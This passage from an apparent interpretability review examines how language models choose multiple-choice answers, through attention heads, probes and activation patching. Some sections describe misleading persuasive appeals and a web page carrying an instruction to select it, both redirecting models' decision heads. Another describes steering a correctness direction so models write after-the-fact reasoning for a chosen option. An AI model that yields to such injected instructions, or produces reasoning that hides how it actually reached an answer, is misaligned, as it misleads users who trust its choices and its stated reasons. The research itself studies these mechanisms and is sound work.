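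Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features. In the heads that carried the "B" information, correct-answer features on the key side raised the score by interacting with a constant bias in the query and, separately, with features that are active when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly in a multiple-choice question.

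The team then weakened the correct-answer feature at option B, either alone or while strengthening it at A or C, and report that the effect on the model's answer confirmed the mechanism. They changed the feature only in the input to the heads' keys, from the start of one option's content to the start of the next option's content, a span that includes the next label. The experiment therefore supports a role for correct-answer features in directing attention, but doesn't identify which token in that span the heads rely on.

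They also tried to find out how the model produces the feature. The model seemed to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War II" in the question, but much of the feature's input came from the autoencoders' errors, which have no interpretation.

A simpler prompt from the same paper, which asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow, suggests how a model might judge an option. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads in Haiku attends from the colour back to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't match. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries flipped the answer from yes to no. There was no clear sign that Haiku first recalls the right colour and then compares it with the one in the prompt. If similar heads also work on answer options, a model could recognise 1945 as correct on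 reading it, without first working out the answer.

Models other than Haiku also have correct-answer features. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a correctness direction in three model families, at the last few tokens of each option and the delimiter after it. Steering along this direction made the models write reasoning supporting whichever option the researchers chose. Models did less of this after-the-fact reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, where they may not have an answer ready when they finish reading the options.

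### A correct judgement and a wrong answer

The model can choose the wrong letter even when the correct-answer feature is more active on the right option. When a statement of harmful intent cut Haiku's accuracy on 129 two-option questions from 100% to about 48%, Goel and colleagues found that this feature was weaker overall but still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The model had mostly judged the options correctly, but the heads often selected the wrong one.

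They traced the failure to a second interaction in the same heads. On ordinary text, one feature is active when the model detects a harmful request and offers something else instead. On these prompts, that feature appeared in the queries, where it interacted with harm-related features in the keys and lowered the attention score. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. It added a competing term to the score, which often left the wrong option slightly ahead. The query feature had almost no interaction with the correct-answer features, so it did not cancel them directly.

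Suppressing this one query feature brought accuracy back to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. On the key side, weakening the harm-related feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many layers and features.

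These are preliminary notes on one model, and the feature's name is the researchers' interpretation of when it is active. The suppression experiment is still good evidence that the choice of letter depends on the query as well as on the judgements stored at the options. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements, so later training must have either created the interaction or activated it.

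### Putting the options before the question

The causal mask lets us test how far models need correct-answer features. If a prompt lists the planets and then asks which is closest to the Sun, the activations at "Mercury" cannot depend on the question, so the model can store facts about Mercury there but cannot mark it as correct.

*“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* uses this point as an objection. It also gives an example where the feature would fail even with the question first. If the question asks which of two rock-paper-scissors hands wins, the model can't determine whether the first hand wins until it has processed the second.

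The experiment used the three pairs of a Llama 3 model and a question set described earlier, which were chosen because the model had at least 90% accuracy in both orders. For each pair, the lists of output heads for the two orders were nearly identical, and the top heads were ranked the same. This included the 70B model on school science questions. Since the model cannot use correct-answer features when the options come first, the post concludes that these features are not the main mechanism in either order.

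The lists show that the last step is largely the same whether the question or the options come first. But as long as a correct letter head's query points to the right item, its direct effect doesn't depend on how that query was produced. A content gatherer could find Mercury through a correct-answer feature when the question comes first, and by matching Mercury to the question when the options come first. If both routes produce a query for "second item", the output heads and their ranking would not change. The post acknowledges that a circuit based on correct-answer features might act through indirect effects or through the same heads.

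The choice of cases also matters. A model that scores above 90% whether the question or the options come first must have a good way to answer without correct-answer features, so it depends on them least in these cases. On another set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 92% with the question first and 55% with the options first. This drop suggests that some models rely heavily on having read the question before the options, although the post describes the usual drop as small, and accuracy rose in some cases.

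### Two ways of selecting from a list

Comparing the output heads does not show whether their inputs differ between the two orders. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in Llama 3.3 70B in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. In their main task, the model had to pick an item from a short list, such as the fruit from "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", and answer with its name.

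Researchers found a group of mostly middle-layer heads that, when the question follows the list, attend from the end of the prompt to the matching item. They took these heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. The model then chose the fruit in the new list 86% of the time, so the queries held a description of what to look for that also worked on items outside the original list. When the researchers also swapped the fruit's keys with those of another item, the model chose that other item in 78% of cases, so the match depends on the meaning stored in the keys.

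This closely matches what Lieberum and colleagues had guessed about content gatherers. The same kind of head also matters for lettered options. When the options were labelled a to f and the question came at the end, disabling 45 of these heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 0.4%, while disabling 45 random heads had no effect.

With the question before the list, inserting the queries had almost no effect on the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was now judging each item as it read it and storing a flag on the matching one. To remove any such flag, they replaced the residual stream at every item with the stream for the same word in a neutral text:

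| Order | Accuracy after replacing the item vectors |
|---|---|
| Question before the list | 46% |
| Question after the list | 96% |

In both orders, the replacement removes everything the items had absorbed from the prompt, including their place in the list. This barely lowered the score when the question came last, so the large drop in the first row comes from losing what the question had added to the items. A difference in difficulty can't explain the contrast, since the unaltered model scored 99% in both orders.

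They also flagged a wrong item as correct. They replaced the vectors of all the items with vectors from runs that asked other questions, and only one item's vectors came from a run in which it was the right answer. They then patched in the final-token state from a run that asked a second question. The flagged item answered neither that question nor the one in the prompt, but the model chose it when they patched the final-token state in an early layer. When the question came after the list instead, flagging an item made almost no difference.

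The same model can select an item in either way, depending largely on the order of the prompt. But queries taken from question-first prompts still worked 40% of the time when inserted into prompts with the question last. The final position therefore holds some description of the target even when the model relies mainly on flags, which may partly explain why the lists of output heads in the LessWrong post hardly changed. The flag experiments used answers in words rather than letters, however, so they don't show how a flag would reach a correct letter head.

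Results from lettered questions support the same conclusion. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters reading-comprehension questions with four options. The question always came before the options, but the passage came either at the start or at the end. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which is close to the accuracy with no passage.

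Even when the passage comes after the options, the final position can attend to it, so the models had access to the evidence but made little use of it. Ok and Lee attribute this to the options' vectors, which cannot reflect a passage that comes later. Results from encoder-only models such as BERT support this explanation. These models have no causal mask, so they read text in both directions, and the order made almost no difference to their results.

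They then intervened in both orders:

| Prompt and change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to the passage | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, option vectors taken from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, options repeated after the passage | 62.8% |

Blocking the attention brought accuracy well below the passage-last score, so it probably disrupted more than the models' use of the evidence. The patch in the fourth row is a better test because it adds information instead of removing it. Patching only the option vectors, in the middle and later layers, recovered about 40% of the gap. The letter a model gives therefore depends partly on what it worked out about the options while reading them. That information doesn't have to be a single correct-answer feature, since the patch transferred the whole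 vector.

Together with the LessWrong results, this suggests that comparing options with the question at the end of the prompt works for easy questions or large models, while smaller models do much better on harder questions if they can evaluate the options as they read.

### Probing and patching the line breaks

Wong and colleagues looked for correct-answer features at the line break after each option, in prompts that put the question before the options. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on science questions to predict from the residual stream at that position whether the model would choose that option. The probe was weak in early layers and improved with depth. When they applied it to the colour questions without retraining, it always scored the right option highest from layer 12 onwards in Llama 3.2 3B and from layer 20 in Qwen3 8B. A probe trained on the colour questions would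 be poor evidence, because it might only detect that a colour word had appeared in the question. Training on science questions gives the probe less opportunity to learn that shortcut.

A second probe had to name the winning option from a single position near the end of the prompt. To see whether it reads the option's place or its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, kept the contents in order, and scored the same probe in both ways:

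| Position | Scored by the option's place | Scored by its new letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Strong in the middle layers | Fails in every layer |
| Tokens of "Answer: (" | Fails in late layers | Close to perfect in late layers |

This is the basis for their two-stage account: content first, letter later.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so they also intervened. At the line break after an option, they changed the residual stream only along the direction $w$ that the first probe had learned. If $s$ is the stream's component along $w$, then

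$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{second}} + (s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{second}})\, w$$

where "second" is a prompt with two labels or two contents swapped, and the scores come from matching options in the two runs. Wong and colleagues matched options either by label or by content. The table shows how much of the original letter's logit each patch restored (1 is full recovery), next to the results of replacing the whole vector, some of which appeared earlier:

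| Swapped | Matched by | Llama 3.2 3B, one direction | Llama 3.2 3B, whole vector | Qwen3 8B, one direction | Qwen3 8B, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Label | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Labels | Content | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Contents | Label | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Contents | Content | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The contrast between 0.87 and −0.01 looks as if the direction were tied to the letter, and Wong and colleagues do describe it as coupled to the symbol. But a plain correctness score would give the same result. Take the astronomy question and swap the first two labels, so that the second prompt reads "(B) Venus (A) Mercury" and the answer becomes A. Let the score be 1 for a correct option and 0 for a wrong one:

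| Option in the second prompt | Score before the patch | After matching by content | After matching by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B) Venus | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (A) Mercury | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Matching by content replaces Mercury's score with its identical score from the other run, so the model's answer should not change. Matching by label moves the high score to Venus, so the answer should shift to B. The result of 0.87 is therefore strong evidence that Llama 3.2 3B uses something like a correct-answer feature. In Qwen3 8B, the same change recovers less than half of the effect, so a single direction captures only part of what that model uses.

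In the whole-vector patch with the labels swapped and the options matched by content, Mercury is still the right answer and in the same place in the list. The main difference is that the vector at the line break after "Mercury" now comes from a run in which Mercury was labelled B. In Llama, this completely restores the logit of B, although the label in front of Mercury is still A. The model must therefore be able to get the letter from the line break as well as from the label. This agrees with the correct-newline heads found in other Llama 3 models, and with the first step of the hypothesis for Haiku, in which the letter moves forward to the content.

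Patching the second probe's directions, by contrast, had almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer", but a large effect at the final bracket. When only the labels differ, the winner's place is the same in both prompts, so patching a signal for place would change nothing. But the patch also had almost no effect at those two positions when the contents differed. The winner's place can be decoded at the end of the list, but the model does not seem to take its answer from there, at least not along the directions the probe found. The heads at the final position may instead attend to the individual options, as Chinchilla's content gatherers do.

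The experiments by Wong and colleagues show that when the question comes first, the models store a judgement at each option, and that changing this judgement in Llama 3.2 3B changes the letter it answers with. This doesn't contradict the claim that models can answer without a stored judgement, because the experiments never put the options first. The experiments also patched the residual stream rather than particular heads, so they can't show which heads read the judgement.

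The matter is still open for Chinchilla, because its prompts had the question first and both methods were available. Sen Sharma and colleagues' patch would distinguish them. The test would keep the same four planets and replace a content gatherer's query in the original prompt with its query from a prompt that asks which planet is called the Red Planet. If the gatherer then attends to Mars, its query contains the question. If it still attends to Mercury, it is using information already stored there that marks Mercury as correct.

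## What the search finds in other models

Outside researchers have no access to Chinchilla's weights, so later studies searched open models. Most also changed the method and the prompts, and any of these changes could explain why they found different heads.

### Two answers from one Olmo model

Wiegreffe and colleagues searched Olmo 7B Instruct with both patching and direct attribution, so the two methods can be compared on the same model. As described earlier, when the second prompt had the correct option in another place, patching the residual stream switched the answer to the second prompt's letter only from layer 24 onwards. This held for both the colour questions and HellaSwag, although layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect on HellaSwag.

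To find the source of the effect, they patched each layer's attention and MLP outputs separately, then individual heads in the last ten layers. Nearly all of the effect came from a single attention head in layer 24.

Direct contributions pointed instead to the few active attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29. A small invented circuit shows how both results can be right. Suppose the head in layer 24 writes which option is correct, in a direction that has no effect on the label logits. One head in each of layers 26, 27 and 29 uses this information to add 2 to the chosen letter. The original answer is B, and the second prompt's answer is C:

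| Output replaced | Direct contribution to B before the patch | B's logit after the patch | C's logit after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | 0 |
| Layer 24 head | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Layer 26 head | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 27 head | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 29 head | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Direct attribution gives the layer 24 head a score of zero and ranks the three later heads first. Patching identifies only the layer 24 head, because changing its output redirects all three later heads. Patching any one of the later heads leaves the other two writing B, so the answer stays the same.

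The later heads are output nodes, and the layer 24 head is one of their inputs, so it may act like Chinchilla's content gatherers. This is a guess, because the comparison depends on where the heads attend. Plotting the attention of Olmo's layer 24 head and of the active heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 would test it.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the same general arrangement. In each model, one to three middle layers determined the answer, mainly through attention, and later layers raised the chosen letter's logit. The specific layers differed between models, even between Olmo and Llama, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Within a model, the same layers mattered on all three datasets, although accuracy varied a lot across datasets. The location of these steps therefore seems to depend less on the question's difficulty than on the model.

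### The late switch to unfamiliar labels

In the logit lens readings described earlier, Olmo and Qwen gave some probability to A, B, C and D before switching to the labels in the prompt (Q, Z, R and X). The switch was abrupt and came at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. A second set of random letters (O, E, B and P) gave the same result. When the labels were 1 to 4, A, B, C and D never got a noticeable probability.

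Layer 29 also mattered when Wiegreffe and colleagues patched Olmo. When they patched from a prompt with random letters into one with A to D, the new letter clearly replaced the old one only from that layer on, five layers later than when they moved the answer. They suggest that the model settles on unfamiliar labels late, which could explain why some models do badly with them.

But patching between prompts with letters and prompts with numbers also took effect at layer 29, and numbers involved no detour through A to D. A simpler explanation covers both cases. Suppose that layer 24 supplies the place of the correct option, as the researchers suspect, and that later heads fetch the label at that place. Let the original answer be B and the second prompt's answer be Z, with both in second place:

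| Residual stream patched after | What the patch carries | What later heads fetch | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 24 | "Second option" | The second label in the original prompt | B |
| Layer 29 | The letter Z | Nothing more is needed | Z |

On this account, a patch between label sets takes effect late whether or not the labels are familiar, because the label itself reaches the final position late.

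The early probability on A to D needs a separate explanation. The signal for "second option" may partly overlap with the unembedding row for B, since the second option is nearly always B in training data. If so, B should get most of the early probability when Z is correct, and C should get most of it when R is correct. If A to D all rise together regardless of which option is correct, the model is probably preparing to output a typical option letter.

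### Select-and-copy heads

Another approach ignores the logits and asks whether a head's attention would choose the right option. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, call heads that pick out the right option and copy information from it select-and-copy heads. They look for them with a query-key score, or QK-score. If $t_i$ is the position of the line break after option $i$ and $N$ is the final position, a head's score for that option is

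$$S(i) = q_N \cdot k_{t_i}$$

The head's choice is the option with the highest score. In the astronomy question, a head chooses B if its query matches the key at the line break after "Mercury" better than the keys at the other line breaks.

The QK-score differs slightly from the attention score that the model uses. Llama and many other recent models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score therefore depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. The QK-score uses the vectors before this rotation, so distance does not affect it.

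To find the best head, the researchers scored every head on 5% of a dataset, kept the one that chose the right option most often, and tested it on the remaining questions. Each dataset had about 10,000 questions, and each question had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", that were never correct. These options help expose heads that ignore the question. A head that always picks the last option gets 25% with four options but almost nothing with six, while the accuracy of a head that responds to the content barely changes.

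In many cases, the best head was more accurate than the model's own answer. These are the results for the Llama 3.1 8B base model. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and HaluDialogue asks for the most suitable reply in a conversation:

| Dataset | Model's answer, 0-shot | Best head, 0-shot | Model's answer with label bias removed, 0-shot | Model's answer, 5-shot | Best head, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
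| MMLU | 59.0% | 63.4% | 62.4% | 63.7% | 62.0% |
| CosmosQA | 80.6% | 84.0% | 84.7% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| HellaSwag | 38.8% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2% | 57.0% | 58.3% | 61.3% | 67.0% |

The largest gain in any Llama 3 model was on HaluDialogue, where a single head of Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.7% and the model itself scored 18.9%. However, Llama 3 70B scored slightly higher than its best head on MMLU (75.3% against 74.5%) and HellaSwag.

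Tulchinskii and colleagues interpret the gap as knowledge that the middle layers contain and later layers tend to override. The column with label bias removed suggests that, at least for this model, most of the information about the right option reaches the output but is hidden by a preference for particular labels. The column uses PriDe, a method that estimates the model's fixed preference for each label from a small sample of questions and corrects for it. On HellaSwag, this correction raised accuracy by 24.2 points, nearly as much as the 24.6 points gained by reading the best head. PriDe works only on the output probabilities, so the information it recovered must already have been in them.

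The results at the label positions suggest one reason examples help. When the researchers scored heads by their keys at the labels instead of the line breaks, the heads' choices were almost useless without solved examples, but some heads chose well with five. Llama may therefore identify the right option without examples but have trouble finding its label. That would make label bias more likely to determine the answer, though nobody has tested this link directly.

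Four heads in Llama 3.1 8B (L16 H19, L17 H26, L17 H29 and L18 H9) were more accurate than the model's own answers on all four datasets. They also did well on questions that only require matching a given word to an option, where the top 20 heads scored at least 99.5% in English and at least 98.5% in French, Italian and Russian.

A group of heads chosen on the word-matching questions scored 61.7% on MMLU, close to the 63.4% of the head chosen on MMLU itself, but only 49.1% on HellaSwag, which has longer options. So a synthetic task may miss heads that matter for other kinds of question, even though Chinchilla used largely the same components for word matching and MMLU.

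The QK-score measures whether a head selects the right option, but not whether the model uses that head's output. To test this, Tulchinskii and colleagues set the outputs of all the select-and-copy heads to zero, and Llama's accuracy dropped almost to chance. This is good evidence that the group matters, but the group included every head with an above-chance QK-score, so the result does not show that the four best heads are essential.

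They also tried to find these heads without using the right answers, by looking for heads that attend strongly to the options overall but unevenly between them. This method ranked L16 H19 near the top, along with other heads that were poor at picking the right option. A head can attend mostly to the wrong option, so its attention pattern alone doesn't show that it is useful.

### Copy heads in vision-language models

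A year later, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* looked at models that answer questions about images and identified the copy heads mentioned earlier. These heads attend to the labels, so they are closer to Chinchilla's correct letter heads than to the select-and-copy heads in Llama. The researchers found them on V\*Bench and then used the same heads on another dataset, A-OKVQA.

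The attention margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest attention weights on the labels. These are the averages for each label set:

| Labels | Attention margin, V\*Bench | Accuracy, V\*Bench | Attention margin, A-OKVQA | Accuracy, A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.651 | 80.1% | 0.609 | 87.5% |
| A, B, C, D | 0.648 | 79.6% | 0.596 | 87.6% |
| Names of Greek letters | 0.620 | 76.7% | – | – |
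| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.543 | 75.5% | 0.526 | 85.7% |
| I, II, III, IV | 0.499 | 74.3% | 0.509 | 86.2% |

The correlation between margin and accuracy is 0.93 on both datasets, but each has only four or five label sets. On A-OKVQA, the accuracies span just two points, and Roman numerals have a smaller margin than ordinary numbers but a higher accuracy. Greek names rarely label options in training data, yet they did better than numbers, so familiarity alone can't explain why some labels work better than others.

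The same study found that some tokenisers merge the opening bracket with the label, so "(A)" becomes "(A" and ")", and the token "A" never appears in the prompt. Prompt formats that caused this merging lowered accuracy by an average of 43 points in LLaVA-1.5, 31 in LLaVA-OV and 18 in Qwen2-VL. If these models answer by copying the label token, accuracy should fall, because the prompt no longer contains that token. But accuracy did not fall in Phi-4 or Qwen2.5-VL, so some models can recover the letter from the merged token.

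### Decision heads and persuasion

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* paired factual questions with misleading appeals to logic, credibility or emotion. The appeals caused wrong answers on 34% of the questions that Gemma 3 12B had answered correctly and up to 63% of those that Olmo 2 7B had answered correctly.

In the clean runs used for patching, a neutral sentence replaced the appeal. A head's recovery score is the average rise in the probability of the original answer when its output comes from the clean run. The researchers call the heads with the highest scores decision heads. A second test had the models choose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an instruction to select it:

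| Model | Decision head | Recovery, factual questions | Recovery with three directions only | Recovery, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | L17 H24 | 47 points | 50 points | 32 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | L29 H11 | 66 points | 80 points | 27 points |
| Olmo 2 7B | L18 H19 | 36 points | 34 points | 21 points |
| Qwen3 4B | L24 H29 | 28 points | 29 points | 14 points |
| Qwen3 4B | L24 H31 | 36 points | 37 points | 10 points |
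| Qwen3 4B | Both together | 80 points | 82 points | 48 points |

In Llama, the next-best head recovered only 12 points on the factual questions. Patching Qwen's two heads together recovered more than the sum of their separate scores, probably because when only one is patched, the other still writes the wrong option. Chinchilla's output nodes also gave a much clearer result when patched together.

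The fourth column shows the effect of patching only the three directions along which each head's output varied most. Patching the rest of the output changed the recovery by at most about two points. In Llama's L17 H24, the outputs along these three directions form four clusters, one for each option. When an appeal succeeds, the output moves from the correct option's cluster to the cluster for the option the appeal supports.

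### What a decision head copies

The jump could come from a change in where the head attends or in the values it reads there. To test which, the researchers patched only the attention pattern of L17 H24 and kept the values from the misled run. This recovered 42 points, compared with 47 when they patched the head's full output, so the appeal works mainly by redirecting the head's attention.

The head then copies information from the option it selects. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each option's tokens and passed the result through the head's OV circuit. The resulting vector for each option had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the head's actual output when it selected that option.

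A single direction in the keys largely determines which option the head attends to. Let $r_N$ be the residual stream at the final position and $r_j$ the stream at an option's token, both just before the head's layer. The researchers approximated the attention score, apart from the usual scaling, as

$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q \cdot r_N)\; c\; (u_k \cdot r_j)$$

where $u_q$ and $u_k$ are learned directions and $c$ is a positive constant. The first factor is the same for every option and was positive on all the prompts tested. It therefore affects how sharply the head concentrates its attention, while the option with the largest value of $u_k \cdot r_j$ gets the most. For example, if the product of the first two factors is 2 and the options' values are 0, 3, 1 and 0, their scores are 0, 6, 2 and 0, and B gets about 98% of the attention on the options. If an appeal for C raises its value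 to 5, C's score becomes 10 and C gets about 98% instead.

Raising this value at the end of an option made all four models more likely to select that option. The appeal changes this value through heads in earlier layers, which attend to keywords in the appeal and write to the options' tokens. When the researchers changed these earlier layers but held the decision heads' attention fixed, most of the effect on the answer disappeared.

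This resembles the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which heads attend to options that carry a correct-answer feature. In both accounts, the options' tokens already contain a judgement, and the query does little to distinguish between the options. Both also require the question to come before the options.

### How decision heads compare with Chinchilla's heads

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* argues that decision heads are more like content gatherers than like correct letter heads. They attend mainly to the line break after an option, whereas correct letter heads attend to the label itself. The tetrahedron appears in the keys that help Chinchilla's correct letter heads select a label, but in decision heads it appears in the information they copy.

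The comparison doesn't show whether a decision head writes the option's position or its letter, because the labels were always A to D in order and the second option was always B. If the head writes only "second option", a later head still has to look up the letter, as in Chinchilla. If it writes the letter itself, that step may be unnecessary. Repeating the patching with shuffled labels would distinguish the two.

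It is also unclear whether decision heads are output nodes, because the recovery score measures total effect. Llama's L31 H1, which recovered 11 points, is more likely to be one. Only the last layer's MLP comes after it, so most of its effect must be direct.

Decision heads also affect answers outside persuasion. The researchers used questions from BBQ, a benchmark where the first version of a question has too little information to answer and the second adds the missing evidence. They patched each head's output from the second version into the first. Llama's L17 H24 and Gemma's L29 H11 again had the largest effects, changing the answer to the right one in 45% and 47% of cases. Qwen's L24 H29 also ranked first but changed only 6% of the answers, because Qwen started with a much stronger preference for "cannot be determined".

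### Differences from the model and from the method

Only a few of these comparisons change just the model or just the method. The Olmo 7B Instruct results all come from the same model, so the difference between layer 24 and layers 26 to 29 must come from the method. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* used the same procedure on its four models, so the differences between their heads mostly reflect the models. These heads are at fairly similar relative depths, from just over halfway through Llama to two thirds of the way through Qwen.

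The prompts can also change which head ranks first, even with the same model and score. Gemma's top head was L29 H11 on the factual questions but L28 H6 on the web pages. Olmo 2's top head changed from L18 H19 on the factual questions to its neighbour L18 H18 on BBQ. So when one study finds a head in layer 24 of an older Olmo and another finds one in layer 18 of Olmo 2, the difference could come from the model, the prompts, or both.

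Some scores also select heads by where they attend. The QK-score finds heads that match the query to a line break because it compares the query only with the keys there. The vision-language study chose its heads for their attention to labels. Direct effects and patching don't select heads this way, so they are better evidence about where the important heads attend.

By QK-score, the best head for HaluDialogue in Llama 3.1 8B was L17 H24, the same position as the decision head that patching found in Llama 3 8B. The two models are separate releases, so the match is meaningful only if the head has the same role in both after training. But a chance match is unlikely among 1,024 heads, and the two searches used different prompts and scores.

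| Study | Model | Contrast prompts | Selection score | Heads found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla 70B | None for the ranking | Net direct effect | 32 heads, led by L40 H62 |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues, patching | Olmo 7B Instruct | Correct option moved | Total effect on the label logits | One head in layer 24 |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues, direct contributions | Olmo 7B Instruct | None | Label logits written by each head | One to four per layer, mainly in layers 26, 27 and 29 |
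| LessWrong post on correct-answer features | Three Llama 3 models | None for the ranking | Direct effect | Heads that read labels, line breaks or the last tokens |
| Tulchinskii and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | None | Accuracy of the query-key match at line breaks | L16 H19, L17 H26, L17 H29, L18 H9 |
| *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* | Vision-language models | None | Strong attention to labels | A group of copy heads |
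| *How LLMs Are Persuaded* | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Olmo 2 7B, Qwen3 4B | Neutral sentence or misleading appeal | Probability recovered by patching | L17 H24; L29 H11; L18 H19; L24 H29 and L24 H31 |
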